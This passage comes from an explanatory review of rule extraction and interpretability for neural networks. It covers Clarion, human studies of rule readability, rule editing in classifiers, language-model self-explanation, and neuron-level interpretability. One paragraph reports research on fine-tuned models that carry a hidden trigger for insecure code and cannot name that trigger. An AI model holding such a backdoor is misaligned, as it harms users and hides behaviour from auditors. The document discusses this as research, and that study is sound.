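Slusarz and Sun also modelled the 1989 experiment by Stanley and colleagues. People set the workforce of a simulated sugar factory, on a scale of 12 levels, to keep production at a target. Production was twice the workforce minus the previous production, plus or minus up to one level of noise. In another version, they had to keep a simulated person "very friendly". The scores are the average number of trials out of ten within one level of the target:

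| Group | Factory, people | Factory, Clarion | Person, people | Person, Clarion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 1.97 | 2.28 | 2.85 | 2.61 |
| Described their thinking | 2.57 | 2.95 | 3.75 | 4.19 |
| Saw 12 correct examples | 4.63 | 4.09 | 5.33 | 5.43 |
| Received a simple rule | 4.00 | 4.07 | 5.91 | 5.07 |

Slusarz and Sun count these improvements as synergy, but the experiment had no group that relied on explicit knowledge alone. It therefore shows that explicit help improves performance, but not that the combination works better than either part alone.

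The simple rule was to choose the workforce level halfway between current production and the target. Apart from noise, this solution is exact. If production is 4 and the target is 8, a workforce of 6 gives 2 × 6 − 4 = 8. Always following the rule would put someone within range at least two thirds of the time, even when they had to round the halfway point. People given the rule averaged 4.0 in the factory, so they cannot have applied it consistently.

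Explicit thinking can even hurt performance. In a 1988 experiment by Berry and Broadbent, the simulated person reacted either to the participant's latest input or to the one before it. Telling people to look for the pattern helped in the first case and hurt in the second, where the pattern was harder to notice. Clarion showed the same tendencies, but only slightly. Once people knew which input mattered, they improved in both cases, and so did Clarion.

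Outside assessments of Clarion are more reserved. *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* (2026) finds that Clarion has simulated fewer human behaviours than ACT-R, a rival model of the mind, and has not yet been shown to use its acquired knowledge robustly and flexibly.

### A language model as the lower level

Large language models are an obvious candidate for the implicit level because their knowledge is stored in their weights. *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (2024) considers using a language model in Clarion only for communication, as memory, or for all implicit processes, including perception and the control of movement.

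Killian and Sun (2025) began with a modest version of this in *Rule Extraction from Large Language Models within the Clarion Cognitive Architecture*. Their system predicts personality traits from essays. Its lower level uses SBERT, a network that converts sentences into lists of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. A window slides along the text to find n-grams (runs of consecutive words), and a modified form of Clarion's algorithm turns them into rules. For example, a rule might be that an essay containing "never go out" suggests that its writer is an introvert.

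Killian and Sun see potential for better predictions and explanations, but they describe the experiments as ongoing and give no figures. It may also be hard to keep such rules faithful to the network. SBERT's output depends on the whole sentence, so it can differ between "I never go out" and "my brother says I never go out, but I do" even though both satisfy the same rule.

### Blocked and interleaved examples

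Sun and colleagues designed Clarion with two separate levels. *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024) shows that a single network can learn in two ways that resemble those levels. In-weight learning is ordinary training, which changes the network's weights. In-context learning uses examples in the network's input without changing the weights. For example, a language model given "strawberry: red, banana: yellow, plum:" can often continue correctly without training on that task.

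The researchers compared presenting examples one category at a time (blocked) with presenting them in a random mixture (interleaved). Interleaving here means mixing the examples given to a single learner. It is unrelated to alternating between a network and a rule learner, either of which could receive blocked or interleaved examples.

People tend to learn better from blocked examples when a simple rule defines the categories, and from interleaved ones when no simple rule does. Russin and colleagues reproduced both effects with items that had two features, like the length and angle of a line. A single feature determined the category in one condition, while both features mattered in the other.

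A network that could learn only through its weights did better with interleaved examples, with or without a simple rule. When the examples were blocked, with all of category A first, training on B overwrote what the network had learned about A, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The researchers then trained a network on many similar tasks so that it could learn from context. This network did better with blocked examples when there was a simple rule. Without one, learning from context failed, and the resulting errors changed the weights, so the advantage of interleaving returned.

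They also tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on a task in which an animal's colour determined one coordinate of its location and its species determined the other. Given nine examples, both models could place many of the 16 unseen combinations, and they did better when the examples were blocked. Both did poorly when the coordinates were rotated so that no simple rule applied.

This weakens the argument that human order effects require two separate systems. But the small network did better with blocked examples because it had been prepared on blocked tasks with simple rules. The language models had no such preparation, and Russin and colleagues can only speculate about why they also did better with blocked examples.

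Order can also help ordinary training. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, asked 207 people to classify eight kinds of drawn insects. One feature gave the right answer for six of them, and the other two were exceptions. Each person saw every kind equally often overall, but the share of exceptions either stayed constant, rose from none to half, or fell from half to none. The researchers trained one small network on each person's exact sequence. These are the percentages that had learned both the rule and its exceptions by the final test:

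| Share of exceptions during training | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 44.4 | 41.3 |
| Rising | 65.3 | 51.4 |
| Falling | 19.4 | 29.2 |

These networks learned only through their weights, yet a planned order helped them more than a constant mixture. Rubruck and colleagues argue that learners first settle on the simple rule and stop using the other features, and that a growing share of exceptions helps them start using those features again. They chose the networks' settings to fit the human results, which partly explains why the percentages are similar. But the benefit for exceptions appeared in 34 of the 35 settings they tried.

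### From skills to classifiers

These results matter when an engineer corrects a few of a classifier's rules and retrains the network. Training only on the corrected cases is an extreme form of blocking, and the network could forget how to classify the others. Mixing in earlier cases should reduce this risk.

Clarion's refinement algorithm could also describe a classifier if it counted agreement instead of success. A match would be positive when the classifier gives the class that the rule predicts, and negative when it gives another. The fractions in the information-gain formula would then estimate the rule's precision. In the earlier example, the wider rule would have higher precision and coverage. The algorithm would still need a safeguard against chance, such as the confidence bounds that anchors use.

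Without that change, Clarion's rules can succeed without accurately describing its network. Suppose that in 100 states that satisfy a rule's conditions, the network turns left 60 times and right 40 times, and every turn succeeds. If the agent follows the network each time, the rule "turn left" gets 60 positive matches and no negative ones, because the right turns do not count against it. Yet its precision as a description of the network is only 0.60.

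The maze results also suggest that the two levels behaved differently. In the version where rules decided 80% of steps, the rules alone took 234 steps to cross the larger maze, while the network alone took 1,290. Rules that reproduced the network's behaviour, including its random choices, would have been just as slow. Sun and colleagues wanted a better agent, so for them this difference was an advantage. An auditor would need to know how often the two levels preferred the same action, but the 1996 and 1998 papers do not report this.

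Clarion acts on the combined score from its rules and its network, so a rule would not be the full reason for a decision even if it agreed perfectly with the network. If a bank used such a system, an applicant could satisfy an approval rule and still be refused, and the bank would have to state in its refusal letter whether the rule or the network had made the difference.

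## Do rules help people understand and correct a model?

A refusal letter that quotes a rule is useful only if the applicant can work out what the rule implies. Most research on rule extraction measures readability by counting rules and conditions, which assumes that all conditions are equally hard to read and that shorter is always better. Experiments with people only partly support these assumptions.

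### What slows readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, gave people rule sets about fictional aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. In one version the rules recommended foods, and in the other they recommended medicines. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to control their form, and set three tasks:

- Simulation: choose something that the rules recommend for this alien.
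- Verification: decide whether a given recommendation fits the rules.
- Counterfactual: decide whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien changed.

The rule sets varied in length, in how often conditions recurred and in how many new concepts they defined. A new concept is a combination of conditions that several rules share. A bank might define "stretched" as "high debt or a missed payment" and use that name in its rules, or it might spell out the combination each time. These are the estimated effects on the time people took to answer correctly, in seconds:

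| Change to the rules | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more item in each conclusion | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Concepts spelled out, not named | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| Conditions repeated once more | +0.9 | +1.9 |

The two effects of concepts were statistically significant in both versions, and the effect of repetition in neither. The number of rules and the length of conclusions had significant effects only for medicines, according to the regression table. (The paper's text names the food version, apparently by mistake.)

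New concepts slowed people down more than extra rules did, partly because the task let people skim past rules that didn't apply but required them to use every concept to reach the answer. More surprisingly, naming the concepts added 8 to 13 seconds. Each name adds a line for its definition, but at about one second per line, the three extra lines in an average rule set account for only a few of those seconds. Lage and colleagues suggest that named concepts made the rules harder to scan.

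None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty probably showed up as extra time. An earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), reported a downward trend in accuracy for longer explanations. The 2019 analysis covers only 367 of 900 recruits, mainly because it excluded people who failed the practice questions, so it shows what slows down people who can already use rules but doesn't measure how many people can use them.

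Counterfactual questions generally took people longer to answer than simulation questions, and people got more of them wrong. A refused applicant who wants to know what to change is asking a counterfactual question.

These results complicate the case for making rules compact by adding intermediate concepts. Fürnkranz's *Towards Interpretable Rule Learning* gives the example of checking whether an even number of $n$ yes/no features are present. Ordinary rules need $2^{n-1}$ conjunctions, or 512 for ten features, while with intermediate concepts the number of rules is roughly proportional to $n$. But the reader then has to understand every concept, whereas one of the 512 rules is enough to explain any single case.

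### Longer rules can be more convincing

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) distinguishes comprehensibility, whether people can apply a rule correctly, from plausibility, whether they accept it as an explanation. A short rule is easier to apply but may leave out what would make it convincing. For example, "if it has a trunk, it is an elephant" identifies elephants well but gives a poor idea of what an elephant is.

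A longer rule doesn't always cover fewer cases. In a well-known dataset of mushrooms, the rule "foul odour, therefore poisonous" covers 2,160 mushrooms. Another rule, with five conditions on the veil, gills, bruising, ring and stalk, covers 2,192, and neither rule has an exception in the data.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether smaller models are better. Huysmans and colleagues found in 2011 that people answered more slowly and less accurately with larger models. Allahyari and Lavesson found in the same year that students considered larger models more understandable when they knew the topic, and smaller ones when they didn't. In 1993, Kononenko reported that doctors had rejected rules from a decision tree as too short.

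Fürnkranz and colleagues paid 258 people online to compare 158 pairs of rules. Each pair contained a short rule and a long one that covered a similar number of cases. The table gives the rank correlation between extra length and preference, where a positive value means that people preferred longer rules:

| Topic | Correlation | With a test of "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Poisonous mushrooms | 0.37 | 0.28 |
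| Quality of life in cities | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents | 0.05 | – |
| Film ratings | −0.01 | – |

People significantly preferred longer rules about mushrooms and cities, but length made no detectable difference for the other two topics. The last column comes from a second group, who first had to show that they understood "and". In everyday English, "she invited friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other. Someone who reads a rule this way will think that each added condition makes it apply to more cases. In the second group, the preference for longer rules remained for mushrooms but disappeared for cities.

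The test also raised the failure rate on the entry quiz from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Many readers may therefore misunderstand "and", which joins the conditions in nearly every extracted rule. A bank could avoid the problem by writing "you missed a payment, and your debt is above 40% of your income", because "and" is much less ambiguous when it joins complete statements.

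A third group also saw how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. They preferred rules that were right more often, but the number of films had no detectable effect on their preference. In one pair, a rule was right about 518 of 995 films (52%) and its rival about 29 of 55 (53%). The one-point difference is not meaningful with so few films, but readers who ignore coverage will favour the narrower rule.

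Nobody in these experiments compared the rules with a model, so the results don't measure faithfulness. A bank could add conditions that make a rule more convincing but no more accurate about the bank's model, and a deliberately misleading rule can also be convincing.

### Rules that made players worse

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people play a game better after studying rules learned by a program. The rules came from a logic learner, not a black box, and they describe winning play correctly, so any harm must come from how people use them.

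The Island Game is a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Nine territories replace the nine squares, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The disguise mattered because earlier trials with the ordinary game had shown no consistent effect, which the researchers attribute partly to adults already playing it well.

The program's rules use the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is free:

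- To win in one move, make a move that completes a line.
- To win in two, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.
- To win in three, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that after your opponent's reply you have no pair but can win in two.

Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and were then tested on rotated or flipped versions of the original 15. During training, everyone learned which moves were correct, and half also saw explanations in words and pictures, generated from the rules. The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group, whose scores before training were close to average.

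After training, the group with explanations was better at winning in two moves than the group without them (p = 0.028). Its performance on three-move wins fell (p = 0.005), and the explanations made no difference to one-move wins. The evidence for harm is stronger, because a standard correction for testing three kinds of position requires a p-value below 0.017, which only the three-move result meets. The equivalent analysis of a student sample included nine people, too few to show a clear effect.

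Ai and colleagues explain the results with a "cognitive window". A rule helps if people can learn it and if applying it takes less mental effort than solving the problem directly. They estimate effort by counting the symbols a person has to process at each step. The one-move rule saves no effort, because it only restates what winning means. The two-move rule saves some, because counting pairs is easier than imagining every reply.

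The three-move rule has seven clauses when written out in full, which is too many to learn in a short session. In the researchers' model of learning, people search among possible rules, and each additional clause multiplies the possibilities by 32, so there are about a thousand possible rules with two clauses, a million with four and 34 billion with seven. Judging by their written descriptions, online participants seemed able to learn at most about two clauses and students about four. Nobody described the three-move strategy completely, and following a half-remembered strategy can be worse than relying on one's own judgement.

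This account fits the results well, but Ai and colleagues estimated the limits from the same experiment they used to test the account. The account needs a test on another task, with the limits fixed in advance.

### Correcting a model with counterexamples

People who understand a model's rules may also notice when one is wrong. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) use this in explanatory guided learning, which they present in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*. They designed it to fix a problem with active learning, in which a program selects the cases a person should label, usually those with the least certain predictions. The program rarely selects mistakes the classifier makes with high confidence, so the person doesn't see them and may come to trust the classifier too much.

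The method runs in a loop:

1. Train the classifier on the labelled cases.
2. Extract rules that describe the whole classifier.
3. Show a person the rules and the cases they cover.
4. Ask for a case that a rule gets wrong, with its correct class.
5. Add this case to the training data and return to step 1.

If the bank's rules exclude everyone with less than two years in their job, a loan officer who remembers a newly qualified doctor repaying in full could add that case.

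However, the officer is correcting the rules, and the classifier may not make the same mistakes. It may also make others that the officer cannot find by looking at the rules. The bank should check the classifier's own output for every counterexample.

Popordanoska and colleagues calculate how much this gap can matter. Let $h$ be the trained classifier, $g$ its rules, $h^*$ a perfect classifier and $g^*$ the rules extracted from it. If $L$ is the share of cases on which two of these disagree, and $\rho$ is the largest disagreement between any classifier of this type and its own rules, then

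$$L(h, h^*) \le L(h, g) + L(g, g^*) + L(g^*, h^*) \le L(g, g^*) + 2\rho$$

Even when the person has corrected every error visible in the rules, so that $L(g, g^*) = 0$, the classifier can still be wrong on a share $2\rho$ of cases, which is up to 20% if the rules always match at least 90% of outputs.

The rule-based version, HINTER, usually extracts 5 to 30 rules from a decision tree. The researchers tested it with support vector machines and boosted trees, starting from five labelled cases and adding one in each of 100 rounds. They compared it with two forms of active learning and with guided learning, in which a person supplies examples of each class without seeing any rules. The scores below are F1, averaged over both classes and all rounds:

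| Data | HINTER | Better active learner | Guided learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial clusters | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Wine | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Credit | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| German credit | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Phonemes | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Banknotes, planted errors | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

HINTER had a clear lead on the artificial data, where one class forms 25 separate clusters and an active learner keeps selecting cases near clusters it has already found. It came first or tied for first on eight of the 15 real datasets. The researchers then planted clusters with reversed labels in the same datasets to provoke confident mistakes, and HINTER came first or tied for first on seven. They conclude that it matched or beat every alternative on these altered datasets, but it was eight points behind on banknotes.

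HINTER also did best on the researchers' measure of overselling, which subtracts the classifier's F1 on all test cases from its F1 on the cases shown to the person. This result is almost guaranteed because HINTER looks for cases that the rules get wrong. The result shows that the person sees failures, but someone who sees mostly failures could underestimate the classifier.

Popordanoska and colleagues tested their method without human participants. They simulated the supervisor with a program that had access to every correct label, and in the main experiments it picked the worst rule about 90% of the time. Making it pick the worst rule less often did little harm to the results on the three datasets tested, and the results on German credit improved. A human supervisor would have to judge up to 30 rules in each round without knowing the correct labels, and Popordanoska and colleagues acknowledge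 that this effort is the method's main drawback.

### A doctor edits the rules

In *From explanation to intervention*, Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2024) let a medical expert change the rules directly. They trained a convolutional network to recognise pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays. A method called ERIC then learned a decision tree that predicts the network's output. Like NeSyFOLD's rules, the tree tests whether filters are on. Here, a filter is on for an image if its total activation is above its average over the training images.

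To give the filters meanings, the researchers trained a second network to locate nine parts of the chest and matched each filter to the part where it was most often active. The first tree used five filters. One responded to the upper mediastinum, the area between the lungs, and another to the outline of the heart. Two responded to the right collarbone, and the fifth matched no part of the chest.

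The expert found no meaningful connection between pleural effusion and the last three. The edited tree replaced them with filters for the left and right hilum, where blood vessels and airways enter the lungs. In the table, sensitivity is the share of patients with fluid that a model detects, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears, both in percent:

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Fidelity |
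|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 95.0 | 97.5 | – |
| Extracted rules | 93.0 | 96.0 | 98.2 |
| Edited rules | 93.0 | 96.5 | 97.0 |
| Edited rules, different heart filter | 92.0 | 97.0 | 96.8 |

The expert's changes made the rules more medically sensible with almost no loss of accuracy. The figures for the rules appear to come from the 400 training images, since percentages such as 96.5 are impossible with the 40 validation images in each class. If so, the edited rules classified one more healthy person correctly than the extracted rules did, and the rules' accuracy on new patients is unknown.

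The edit also lowered fidelity by about five images in 400, because it changed the rules but not the network. Ngan and colleagues note that the collarbone may indicate how the patient was positioned. If the network uses position as a shortcut, the edit removed a clue to that problem from the rules.

In separate tests, the researchers set the outputs of some of the network's filters to zero. When they kept only the filters for the four parts of the chest in the edited tree, accuracy fell from 96.2% to 92.0%, roughly doubling the error rate. When they kept only the filters that matched no part of the chest, accuracy was 93.0%. The network had therefore stored much useful information in filters that nobody could interpret, and removing them does more harm than one would expect from the edited rules.

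### Getting an edit into the model

Editing extracted rules doesn't change the model unless someone trains the model to follow the edit or builds the edit into it. Suppose the bank decides that a missed payment should no longer lead to refusal when debt is low, so an engineer changes the first rule to "if missed payment and debt above 40% of income, refuse". Suppose also that four of the 20 applicants have a missed payment and low debt. The network still refuses all four, but the edited rules approve them, so fidelity falls from 0.90 to 0.70. If the bank publishes the edited rules without changing the network, it will be describing a policy that it doesn't follow.

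The engineer could add correctly labelled examples of applicants with a missed payment and low debt to the training data, as in explanatory guided learning, or build the rule into the network's structure or training loss. Either way, the bank needs to test the retrained network on new applicants of this kind, and on everyone else in case retraining has made it worse at classifying them.

The network might also learn a shortcut. If most of the corrected applicants live in one district, it could start approving people because they live there. The bank should therefore check whether changing only an applicant's district changes the output.

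High overall fidelity can hide a failed edit, just as it can hide errors about any small group. If the edit affects 2% of applicants, an unchanged network can still match the new rules on 98% of cases. The bank should therefore measure agreement separately for the applicants whose outcome the edit was meant to change.

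## Can rules describe large language models?

An engineer can easily edit a rule about missed payments and debt because both are already columns in the bank's table. A large language model instead receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, without any such columns, and predicts the next token.

Suppose the bank uses a language model to sort customers' letters into "urgent" and "ordinary". The rule "if the letter contains 'eviction', then urgent" is easy to check, but it misses a customer who writes "we lose the house on Friday". The condition "the writer may lose their home" covers both kinds of letter, but a person or another model has to judge whether each letter meets it. The judge's mistakes can lower the rule's measured fidelity. If the judge is wrong about 5% of letters, a rule that describes the classifier perfectly will score only 0.95.

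The bank can also prompt a language model to state the rule it follows, which isn't possible with other black boxes. The response is another output of the network, so it needs as much testing as any extracted rule.

### Asking the model for its rule

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, tested such answers on models available by mid-2023. Their tests, ArticulateRules, use 29 kinds of rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'" or "contains a digit". Each input is a string of five words or digits, labelled True or False. In one task, the model gets labelled examples and has to label a new string. In another, it has to state the rule behind the examples in its own words or pick it from two options.

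Ordinary examples often fit several rules. If "dog" appears only in lower case, nobody can tell whether "DOG" would count. Sherburn and colleagues therefore altered strings in 15 ways, for example by misspelling or translating the key word. They accepted a stated rule if it matched the intended one, or if it described the model's behaviour on a wide range of ordinary and altered strings.

They tested each model on the three rules for which it labelled ordinary strings most accurately. These are the results in percent:

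| Model | Picked the right rule from two | Stated the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Curie (13 billion parameters) | about 50 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | about 50 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4 (size not public) | 100 | 71.9 |

Each rule had 32 problems, so the last column corresponds to 1, 7 and 69 correct answers out of 96. GPT-3 labelled about 90% of the altered strings correctly for its three rules, so it could apply rules that it could almost never state. GPT-4's score covers only its three best rules out of 29, and these may differ from GPT-3's three.

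A correct answer also doesn't prove that GPT-4 was describing itself. The labelled examples were in its prompt, so it could have worked out the rule from them without knowing how it labels strings. Sherburn and colleagues accept that a high score is necessary for faithful self-explanation but not sufficient.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further on examples of the task) until it correctly labelled over 90% of ordinary and altered strings for ten rules. It still did not state the rule correctly in any of 200 attempts. After more training on correct explanations, its accuracy at stating the rule was 0% for seven of the ten rules and above 15% for only one.

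GPT-3 may also have followed these rules less closely than its scores suggest. When Sherburn and colleagues left strings with Markdown formatting out of the training data, GPT-3 labelled over 90% of such strings correctly for only three of the ten rules, so the intended rule often described its behaviour on unfamiliar input poorly.

Comparing a model with other models can help separate self-knowledge from puzzle-solving. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. These models did better than other models trained on the same data, so the data alone cannot explain their advantage. Their predictions also adapted when the researchers changed a model's behaviour. However, predicting a single answer is easier than stating a rule that covers many answers.

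Betley, Bao and colleagues came closer to rules in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as making risky choices or writing insecure code, without describing it. When asked about themselves with no examples in the prompt, the models could describe what they had learned. Some models had learned to behave this way only when the prompt contained a trigger. These models could sometimes report that they had a hidden trigger, but by default they could not state what it was. Their descriptions therefore gave the rule's conclusion without its condition, which an auditor would need to predict when the behaviour will occur.

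None of these three studies tested a 2026 model. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3 suggests that newer models would state simple rules more often, but a better score on the same test would not show whether they were describing themselves.

### Rules inside attention heads

An auditor who has the weights can look for rules inside the network instead. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, did this for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters. Its attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. At position $t$, a head computes

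$$y_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, W_V x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the list of numbers that represents token $i$, $W_V$ is a matrix of weights, and $a_{t,i}$ is the share of attention that token $i$ receives. The shares add up to 1.

To find conditions for their rules, Friedman and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Two scores then link the features on either side of a head. The attention score measures how strongly a feature of the current token draws attention to a feature of an earlier token. The value score measures how much that earlier feature raises or lowers an output feature. Different combinations of these scores produce three kinds of rule:

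- A skip-gram rule switches an output feature on when two things occur in order, with any text between them. One feature in the first layer responds to "then" if "If" came earlier.
- An absence rule keeps an output feature off when a distracting token is present.
- A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. Another first-layer feature tends to respond more strongly when "games" appears several times.

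One feature activates at "com" if "://" came earlier, as in a web address, but "twitter" suppresses the feature. The word "twitter" has a higher attention score than "://" (0.097 against 0.079) and a value score just below zero (−0.007 against 0.119). Suppose "://" normally receives 60% of the attention and so contributes 0.6 × 0.119 = 0.071 to the feature. If "twitter" takes 40% and leaves "://" with 20%, the total falls to 0.2 × 0.119 − 0.4 × 0.007 = 0.021. Someone who looked only at texts that activate the feature would see web addresses and probably never notice the exception.

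The dictionary for the input has 24,576 features, which gives about 604 million possible pairs for each output feature. Friedman and colleagues take the 100 earlier features with the highest value scores and, for each of them, the 100 current features with the highest attention scores. They then rank these 10,000 pairs, either by multiplying the two scores or by estimating how much each pair affects the output feature on sample texts. With the second ranking, fewer rules cover more of the feature's activations, but they produce more false alarms.

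### How well the attention rules predict

Friedman and colleagues tested how well the skip-gram rules predicted whether a feature was active, using 100 features from each attention head. For each feature, they collected the texts that activated it most strongly and an equal number of random texts that did not activate it. (The paper gives this number as 100 in one place and 150 in another.)

They conclude that about 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well. They report precision and recall (the share of activations that the rules find) only in charts. The rules did worse in higher layers, where they also needed more conditions.

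The test was easier than one on ordinary text would be. If the rules for a feature never predicted "on", their precision counted as 1. Random texts also rarely resemble the ones that activate a feature, so an overly broad rule can go unnoticed, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a set of rules predicts "on" for 95% of the texts that activate a feature and for 5% of the others. With equal numbers of both kinds of text, the rules' precision is 0.95. If only 1% of ordinary texts activate the feature, precision falls to 0.0095/(0.0095 + 0.0495) = 0.16.

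Skip-gram rules also leave out exceptions. Friedman and colleagues give different figures for the share of features affected by absence rules, with over a quarter in their abstract, over a third in their introduction and a majority in their results. Some of the difference may come from the choice of layers, since absence rules are more common in higher ones. Between 5% and 25% of texts that match a skip-gram rule also contain a word that suppresses the feature. The researchers confirmed this effect in the first layer by adding such a word to the start of a text, which lowered the feature's activation.

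Other patterns need several heads. Sawant and Krejčí describe induction heads, which help a model continue "Aunt Sally … Aunt" with "Sally". This pattern can be written as one rule with variables, "if A followed by B appeared earlier, and the current token is A, predict B". Rules about particular tokens would need one rule for every pair of tokens, or about 2.5 billion for a vocabulary of 50,000. Friedman and colleagues describe one head at a time, so their rules don't capture how heads in different layers work together.

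Their rules also predict only output features, which have no formal descriptions of their own. The rules can help an auditor predict when a feature will switch on, but not which word GPT-2 will produce.

### Does a neuron have one meaning?

In the first layer, a condition such as "the earlier token is 'If'" has a clear meaning. Conditions in later layers test learned features that someone must first name, and a sparse autoencoder only approximates the activations it describes. Rules about the network's own neurons would avoid this approximation. These neurons are the hidden units of the MLP layers, which process each token separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these neurons provide as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do, so using neurons need not make descriptions longer.

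Researchers had largely moved away from studying individual neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire, who had helped establish this view, argued that researchers had misread the evidence. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now believes it detects V-shapes.

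In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model, have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2% to 4%. He calls the audit preliminary and warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as a single job.

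In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model, GPT-2 XL. The rise to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison, as the blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*. The Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata, using modern tools, now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points, so the result depends much more on what he counts as a "main meaning".

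A neuron can have one main function by this standard and still be an unreliable condition for a rule. Cammarata describes a neuron that detected "iy", then expanded during training to detect "diy" and eventually "do it yourself". He regards this as ordinary generalisation, but a name such as "contains 'iy'" would describe only part of what the neuron detects, as with image filters.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose and said several of the examples still appear to have more than one meaning. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI…*.

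According to the Hindustan Times, Nanda also says that understanding part of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The same concern applies to rules. Even if every condition had a settled meaning, an auditor would still need to know what the conditions do in combination. Nanda already had reservations about complete explanations before the essay. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why his team had turned from reverse-engineering whole models to work it could test on practical safety problems.

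*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This supports Cammarata, but the test would miss a neuron that adds one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others.

One example shows why a rule needs to describe both when a neuron activates and how it affects the output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a neuron adds the name "John" when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention John.

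### Language models as rule writers

A language model could also write rules for a different model. To describe its letter classifier, the bank could use this loop:

1. Show a language model some letters with the classifier's outputs, and ask it to propose rules.
2. Have a judge apply each rule to new letters without seeing the classifier's outputs.
3. Compare the results, and calculate each rule's coverage and precision.
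4. Return the mistakes to the language model, ask for better rules and repeat.
5. Measure the fidelity of the final rules on letters that no earlier step has used.

The last step matters because a language model can propose rules faster than the bank can collect letters. Suppose it proposes 40 rules, each with a true precision of 0.85, and the bank tests each rule on 20 letters that satisfy its conditions. Each rule has a $0.85^{20} \approx 0.04$ chance of making no mistakes, so one or two of the 40 will probably look perfect by luck. The rules may also sound plausible without being faithful to the classifier.

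Published tests of this full loop on a separate classifier appear to be lacking, so there is no fidelity figure to report for it. Goodfire has tested something similar on single neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used AI agents to run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model with 35 billion parameters, and describe each one in words. They then gave the descriptions to another model, the judge, and tested it in three ways:

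- The judge predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternatives were random texts.
- It simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. This recovered 73% of the damage caused by removing the neuron, measured against the most that a simulation could restore.
- It wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

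The 95% result has the same weakness as the tests on attention features, because random passages are easy to rule out. A harder test would use near misses, such as a letter about a neighbour who may lose their home. The texts written to order show that the descriptions identify something that activates the neurons, but not that they cover everything that does. The simulation is the most informative of the three tests because it measures how well a description can replace the neuron inside the model, but more than a quarter of the recoverable effect was still missing.

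### How much of a model do rules cover?

These methods have described only small parts of language models. ArticulateRules tests a model's behaviour directly, but only on five-word strings and simple rules. The attention study sampled about 5% of the features in each head's dictionary. Cammarata reports that neurons look similar in models with trillions of parameters, but naming a neuron provides only a possible condition for a rule.

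A complete description would also have to combine many neurons for every token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sends each token through a few groups of neurons known as experts. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in these experts, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They regard this as evidence that neurons are manageable units, but the remaining 7.8% still amounts to 320 neurons per token in each layer.

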